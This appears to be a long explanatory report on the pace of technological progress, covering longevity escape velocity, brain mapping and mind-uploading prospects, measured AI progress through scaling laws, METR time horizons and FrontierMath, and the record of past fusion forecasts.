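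Gompertz's rule gives a rough value for that threshold. A person's risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age, so death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year to cancel the increase. Vaupel and colleagues report that the yearly risk of death for Swedish women aged 85 fell from about 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018, an average fall of 1.3% a year. To reach escape velocity, death rates would have to fall more than six times as fast and keep falling at that pace, which would leave them 97% lower after forty years.

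No human result yet supports the idea, because the first step is a treatment that slows or reverses ageing in people, and none exists yet. The next step is for better treatments to follow quickly, which the mouse results partly test. The American programme first reported in 2009 that rapamycin lengthens mouse life. Seventeen years later, no single drug has done better, and the best combination has improved on it by a few percentage points, in males only. This doesn't rule out a breakthrough from a different approach such as reprogramming. But researchers would also have to prove each new human treatment within the extra years of life gained from the last one, and Austad and colleagues expect that proving a longevity drug in ageing people would take decades.

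## Brain mapping and the prospect of mind uploading

Mind uploading would extend life by copying the brain into software instead of keeping the body young. Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain, so the only evidence of progress is in the techniques it would need, which have improved very unevenly.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the first full account of what uploading would require, following a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Engineers would have to scan a brain in fine enough detail, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer. The paper mostly left aside whether the result would be conscious or the same person.

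A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal steps as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or lack it for the same reason the writer did.

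Sandberg and Bostrom argued that one could emulate a brain by knowing its parts, how they connect and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without understanding how the brain produces thought. But they wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless brains have some level of detail below which finer events stop mattering. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits.

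Most workshop participants guessed that the right level was in the first three rows of this table. The years show when $1 million would buy enough processing power for a human brain, depending on which computing trend continued.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Neurons, their connections and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
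| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | Also the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years sooner, which moves the dates in the second row to between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level of detail is enough. They expected emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier, and saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They thought the most likely constraints were computing power and money for scanning.

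### From the worm to the fly

A wiring map, or connectome, records every neuron in a piece of tissue and every synapse, the junction where neurons pass signals. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and an error in any of them can make the map show one neuron as two or join it to a neighbour.

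John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first complete map of a nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They spent 15 years tracing its neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, and combined data from several worms into one map. The table, from Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, lists the main maps since then.

| Year | Map | Neurons | Synapses | Human checking |
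|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, whole nervous system | 300 | about 5,000 | Traced by hand |
| 2020 | Fruit fly, about half the central brain | 22,000 | 20 million | 50–100 person-years |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly, whole brain | 140,000 | 50 million | 33 person-years |
| 2024 | Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells |
| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons |
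| 2025 | Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | – | Complete |

The mouse entry covers 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human entry covers less than a millionth of a human brain. Most of the reconstructed neurons in both contain uncorrected errors. Only the worm and fly maps could serve as the basis for a model of a whole brain.

The workshop thought a scan would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes could already do this, so the difficulty has been imaging enough tissue and tracing the neurons in it. Tracing has become much faster. In a 2018 trial on the fly brain, each neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. The 2024 map took 33 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron, because software did most of the tracing.

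### What a human map would cost

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 614,000 times as many as a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. The drop in cost took 39 years, which means the cost halved about every 5.3 years. The table shows how much further the cost would have to fall and how long that would take at the same average pace.

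| Budget for a human map | Cost per neuron | Fall needed from $100 | Years at the 1986–2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $12 | 9-fold | 16 |
| $100 billion | $1.20 | 86-fold | 34 |
| $10 billion | 12 cents | 860-fold | 52 |
| $1 billion | 1.2 cents | 8,600-fold | 69 |

The starting price is too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more tangled. Correcting the local branches of one difficult neuron in the mouse sample takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 even at $10 an hour. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human correction.

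The cost of correction is also falling fastest. In 2025, an AI system called PATHFINDER let people correct 84 times as much tissue in the same time on high-quality images. If that gain held for a whole mouse brain, the correction cost would fall from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million, about the cost of imaging.

Imaging would then be the bottleneck for a human map. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but roughly 2,700 times the volume, and the cost of imaging depends on volume. Scaling up the Wellcome figures gives $550–820 billion for imaging alone, not including tracing the neurons. Finishing the imaging within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Storage is the easier problem, because compression can already shrink such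 images 128-fold while keeping them usable for tracing.

A cheaper approach may be to enlarge the brain tissue instead of improving the microscope. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells and pulls its contents apart evenly until an ordinary light microscope can resolve them. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons about as accurately as the best electron-microscope projects. Their standard microscope scanned 17 million points a second, compared with 100–200 million for machines that cost millions of dollars. The method can also label particular proteins, which matters for turning a brain map into a model.

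### Models as large as a human brain

Computing hardware is the requirement closest to being met, at least for models with simple neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the survey's online summary, estimates that a human-sized model would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1–3 petabytes of memory. Memory and the speed at which processors exchange data now limit such models more than processing power does.

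Lu and colleagues have already run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took one to two minutes. But no wiring map of the human brain exists, so they set the connections using brain scans that show only how strongly whole regions are linked. The model's 47.8 trillion synapses are fewer than half of even a low estimate for a real brain. When they tuned the model to brain scans of people rating pictures, its activity matched the scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Such scans average over many neurons, so a good match is weak evidence that individual neurons are behaving correctly.

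The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex had a similar problem. Its researchers simulated 4.2 million detailed neurons and inferred the synapses from where the neurons' branches came close together. The simulated activity resembled that of real tissue, but many combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so the resemblance could not confirm that the model worked the same way as the tissue.

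### What models of the fly brain reproduced

The 2024 fly map allowed researchers to test how far real wiring gets them. Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another was

*W* × number of synapses between them × (+1 or −1).

The map supplied the number of synapses. The sign was +1 if the first neuron was predicted to release an excitatory neurotransmitter and −1 if an inhibitory one. Only *W*, the strength of a single synapse, had to be fitted, and it was the same throughout the brain. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

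They then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported this. These results are impressive for a model with one adjustable number. However, Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the survey's favourable account of the model is not independent.

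The model's neurons were silent until stimulated, whereas real brains are always active. It omitted gap junctions, which carry current directly from one neuron to the next, and treated dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory, although they can change how whole circuits behave. It had no body and could not learn. Feeding and grooming were also among the best-understood circuits in the fly, so the model may not score as well on behaviour that depends on memory or mood.

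Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from partial maps, then trained the unknown settings until the network could detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced known properties of real neurons, including which directions of movement they respond to, and it depended heavily on the correct wiring. A different team later connected the model to a simulated fly body, which used it to follow another fly.

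The most agile simulated flies make little use of brain maps. Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual body that walks, flies and makes rapid turns, but they control it with an ordinary artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction, it is a simulation because it reproduces the fly's behaviour without reproducing how its brain works.

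### Forty years of the worm

The main objection to uploading is that a wiring map does not determine what a brain will do. The roundworm, for example, has only 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring map since 1986, yet no model reproduces its full range of behaviour.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals passed only from its nervous system to its body. A 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues added feedback from the body, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. The model includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. The wiring map did not include the strengths of the synapses, so the team adjusted them until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

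In 2023, Randi and colleagues showed why the wiring was not enough. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the map predicted, because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these molecules, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation accounts for them. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections also differ between two worms.

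One reply is that researchers had the map for decades before they had the tools to use it. They first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and only later recorded most of the brain in a moving worm. Even now, the largest recordings cover about half the neurons, for 16 minutes per worm. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. They estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have therefore put far less effort into the problem over the four decades than critics imply.

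A second reply is that the worm is atypical. Most of its neurons seem to send smoothly varying signals instead of the sharp spikes that fly and human neurons use, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. The success of the fly model supports this reply, but only for short-term responses, because flies and people also have neuropeptides, which act outside synapses and probably matter more over hours than over seconds.

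Sandberg and Bostrom never assumed that wiring would be enough, since two of the three levels their workshop favoured include ion currents or chemistry. There is some evidence that a scan of dead tissue can reveal these. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning many such rules in small animals, where scientists can record, stimulate and map the same brain, and then applying them to larger animals.

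Uploading a person would depend completely on those rules. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so nobody could tune the model to the person's own brain activity. The scan would have to show everything that makes the person's neurons behave as they do, except what follows from rules that hold for everyone.

The zebrafish larva may provide a first test of whether a wiring map helps predict brain activity. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons, most of the brain, in one larva for two hours, and in 2025 they expected to finish that larva's wiring map within about a year. They can then compare the recording with predictions from models that do and don't use the map.

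### Whether progress is slowing

Mapping has sped up. The largest map of a brain or part of one grew 73-fold between 1986 and 2020, doubling about every 5.5 years, and then more than sixfold by 2024, doubling every 18 months. But this trend is based on three maps, and the 2025 fly map was only slightly larger. Going from a fly to a human brain would take another 19 doublings. The human map would be finished in about 2106 at the average pace since 1986, or in about 2053 at the 2020–2024 pace. Both dates are for the map alone, and the record is too short to show which is more realistic.

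Recording of neural activity has also improved steadily, and now captures about 100 times as much data per second as in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the speed of measurement. But most of the gain comes from small or shallow regions, and light scatters too much in a mammal's brain for the same methods to reach all of it.

Emulation itself has no comparable record, because researchers have not agreed on how to score an emulation. The few existing models are clearly better than those of 2008, but they reproduce different behaviours in different animals, so comparing them does not show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Emulation is probably behind the roadmap's schedule. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that work on an invertebrate could begin at once, but the 2025 survey still listed a validated emulation of a worm, fish or fly as a goal. Their timetable would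 also put emulations of simple mammals in the 2030s, but the largest mouse-mapping projects under way in 2025 aimed to map 2–3% of the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom were also partly wrong about what would hold the field back. Scanning does need money, as they expected, but computing power has caught up faster than researchers' knowledge of what to run. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. That estimate requires mapping costs to fall much faster than their long-run average rate, perhaps because advanced AI arrives first and does much of the work. It also requires that a simulation can leave out detail below some level, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, which no experiment has yet demonstrated even in a worm.

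## Measured progress in AI

AI has hundreds of tests for measuring progress, while brain emulation has no agreed score. AI has improved very quickly on the best-known tests, even though developers have known since 2020 that extra computing power brings diminishing returns.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Its average error, which researchers call loss, shows how far those predictions fall short. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and model size. Such a curve is a scaling law, and its usual form today is a power law with a floor:

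error = floor + *k* × *C*⁻ᵃ

Here *C* is computing power and *k* is a constant. The floor is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove, and the rest is the reducible error. The 2020 work put the exponent *a* at about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the reducible error by about a tenth, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89.

| Computing power | Reducible error | Points removed by the last tenfold increase |
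|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 |

Returns on training spending diminish severely. If the first model cost $1 million to train, the first tenfold increase would cost an extra $9 million and the fourth an extra $9 billion. Each point removed by the fourth increase would cost more than a thousand times as much as each point removed by the first. Later fits gave steeper curves but the same general shape.

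Progress can still be fast, for two reasons. Developers have increased their computing power exponentially, which turns a flattening curve into a fairly steady fall in error over time. A small fall in error can also make a large difference to what a model can do. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage.

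Computing power alone can't explain the recent gains, so better methods must account for much of them. If mistakes per step followed the 2020 curve, halving them would take about a million times the computing power (2 to the power 1/0.05), yet the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of that length is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to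 the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 10-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take two and a half hours and 91% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks of that length can differ widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the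 rest.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the trend again with harder tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
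| January 2026 tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days in the row above it, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because the choice of tasks can shift the estimate by just as much. On METR's original tasks, models released since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days. All the recent doubling times are clearly shorter than the long-run one.

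The time horizons of individual models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, though the tasks used in 2025 and 2026 differ.

### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizon of any one model. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because models could do most of the tasks. The November set partly fixed this by adding longer tasks.

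*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people doing the same task could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but there isn't enough published data to check whether it did.

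Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so contrived that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace workers. A computer scores every task in the original set, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. METR itself listed these differences from real work and found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR (2026), a note by one of the method's main authors, adds a puzzle from SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success.

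These criticisms limit what we can conclude about ordinary work from a 27-hour horizon. They matter less for the trend, since a fixed set of artificial tasks can still show whether models are improving. The trend would be misleading about the pace of improvement only if models were improving much faster on METR's kind of task than on others. That is possible, because developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark.

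### From 6% to 98% on research-level mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Those in Tier 4 are research-level. The best model in July 2025 solved 6.3% of Tier 4 according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025), and about 5% according to other reports.

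| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The figures between the first and last rows come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

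Part of the final jump may come from repairs to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June revision corrected 12 of the 48 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original 48. Even if it had also been right about all 12 corrected problems, its score on the remaining 41 would have been 73%. The rise to 97.6%, which matches 40 out of 41, is therefore real, but it may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

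OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back, which suggests that leaked answers did not inflate its score.

The test is now of little use for measuring further progress. Scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, so they follow an S-curve even if ability keeps growing at the same pace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives scores of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench.

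### New theorems

A high test score could come from skill at problems whose answers someone already knows. In 2026, AI systems also produced new mathematics.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows barely faster than *n*. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian conjecture says that polynomial formulas for changing coordinates can, under a certain condition, be reversed by other polynomial formulas. The counterexample is an explicit set of formulas, so other mathematicians can check it by direct calculation.

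On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten more problems, which had seen little or no progress for at least a decade, according to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*. One result settled a central question by proving that finite structures cannot approximate some infinite groups, called non-sofic groups. The model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At list prices, the successful attempts would have cost about $2,000.

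The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already on the market have since also proved that non-sofic groups exist. Nobody had asked them the right question before. Published results can therefore lag well behind what models can do.

Announcements also give no success rate, since OpenAI did not say how many other major problems it tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom measured one in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the problems in advance. They selected 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Professional mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so 3% is a remarkable score, but it is far from solving open problems on demand.

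### The wall of 2024 and 2025

Claims that AI was running into diminishing returns were common just before most of these gains. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Many commentators called GPT-5 a disappointment when it came out in August 2025.

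METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, about 60 times that of the original GPT-4. Developers had found a second way to use computing power. They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They also let models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up after these "reasoning models" appeared. All three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

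The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote the essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall", replies that it concerned the limits of pure scaling. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* credits much of the recent improvement to tools attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code. He may be right about the cause. If so, the wall was one S-curve flattening, and a new method started another, as the tokamak did in fusion. People who concluded in 2024 that AI as a whole had stalled were wrong, as the next two years of models showed.

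### Computing power, algorithms and money

Three inputs drive this progress, and they overlap, since money buys computing power and also pays the people who improve the algorithms.

**Computing power.** Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. Revenue at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is a more recent sign of demand. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that it had reached $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, double that of a year earlier.

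The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures progress in algorithms unusually cleanly because contestants train a small language model to the same standard on the same hardware and may change only the method. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is roughly sixfold a year. The model is tiny by current standards, so not every improvement will carry over to large ones.

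In the same contest, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed, with most of the time spent on ideas that fail. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026, and the best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. AI was often cheaper than people for small improvements, but its returns diminished faster as the budget grew.

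**Money.** Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That would be up to about 80% more than in 2025, when Tom's Hardware put their total at about $410 billion, though some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. Spending on AI agents inside the laboratories is growing faster still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days.

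The contribution of each input is difficult to determine. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Both findings can be true, since a company can spend more on staff, experiments and running its models without increasing its training compute at a faster rate.

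### How long the inputs can keep growing

Spending will probably hit a limit first. If it kept growing 80% a year, $740 billion would become about $7.8 trillion by 2030, around a quarter of the American economy. Investors would stop well short of that unless AI earned enormous revenues. Financing is already under some strain. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into spending more cash than their businesses bring in. In November, according to Reuters, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system.

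If companies stopped increasing their spending, the computing power they buy each year would still grow, but more slowly. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, in line with Moore's law, and spending grows by 80% a year. The computing power companies can buy each year then grows about 2.5-fold annually, increasing tenfold in two and a half years. If spending stays flat, a tenfold increase takes more than six and a half years.

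Epoch estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, limited first by electricity supply and then by chip manufacturing. These limits leave room for several more years of growth at close to the recent pace, if someone pays for it, but not for decades. On the 2020 curve, a 10,000-fold increase in computing power cuts the reducible error by 37%.

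Progress after that would depend much more on algorithms. Their limits are harder to estimate, because nobody knows the minimum computing power a given ability requires. In the NanoGPT contest, two years of work on a familiar problem still produced a 33-fold saving. Whether AI can do enough of that work to replace growth in the other inputs is more a question of forecasting than of the record so far.

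### Real work, judgement and physical tasks

Sceptics can make a strong argument from OpenAI's own data on how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| Real research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
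|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the implied task length in October is less than a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks, but it doubled in about five months, nearly as fast as the length on METR's tasks has been growing. The length at 80% success hardly grew. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is based on only two points, and the 80% row extends it to tasks far shorter than those in the data. But Naam reaches a similar figure, 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too long.

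This supports Marcus's complaint that a 50% success rate gives little information about reliability. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if someone can check its work quickly, as in mathematics with Lean. It is much less useful where mistakes are harmful or hard to notice. The results also depend on the kind of work. Agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users.

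AI models are also weak at tasks that no computer can score. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such tasks, but from a much lower level than in coding, where they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

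The gap is widest in physical work. In a January note, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The same model's horizon for software was about two hours. METR also estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Newer models are much better at operating computers, so the gap between computer use and software has probably narrowed. Making coffee also requires a robot, so it falls partly in Thiel's world of atoms.

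Better models also raise productivity by less than their test scores might suggest. METR explained in its January note that even if an AI needs half as many human interventions as before, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take longer to fix. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't examine that gap closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The gap is larger in the wider economy, where Li found no extra productivity growth from the industries adopting AI fastest.

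## How past forecasts of breakthroughs turned out

Forecasters have been badly wrong about most of the technologies covered so far. Engineers and officials expected fusion power and a landing on Mars decades too early, while most of the recent forecasts of AI were too cautious.

### The wait for fusion

According to an old joke, fusion is always thirty years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tests this using statements about the remaining wait from 45 publications dated 1985 to 2022. It fits a curve to the expected wait for the first demonstration plant. The last column adds that wait to the year, which gives the plant's expected date.

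| Year | Expected wait, years | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

If the wait stays the same, the expected date moves back by a year every year, and if the wait shrinks by three months a year, the date moves back by nine months a year. The date stays put only when the wait shrinks by a full year every year, which on this curve first happened between 2012 and 2022. In the decade after 1992, the wait grew by nine years, so the date moved back by 19.

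A straight line fitted to the same statements gives a less hopeful result. The predicted wait for a demonstration plant shrank by 0.25 years per year and the wait for a commercial plant by 0.43, but neither trend was statistically significant. At those rates, both waits would reach zero only around 2100.

The data are also weak. About a dozen of the quotations are versions of the joke, which Takeda and colleagues counted as forecasts because writers chose which number to repeat. That number fell from 50 years in works of 1996–2011 to 40 in 2014–2015 and 30 from 2018. Changes in the joke may therefore explain some of the measured fall in the predicted wait for commercial plants.

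No power station runs on fusion, so every date in the collection that has already passed was too early. One of the most recent of these, 2026, comes from a 2016 article that described commercial fusion electricity as "probably still 10 years away".

### Dates that depended on a budget

The most detailed early forecast was *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, then the American energy research agency. It set out five levels of effort and gave several dates, with a cost for each. The costs cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration plant starts.

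| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Cost, billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | – |
| Moderately expanding | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Going slowly would have saved money each year but not overall, because laboratories and staff cost money for as long as a programme lasts.

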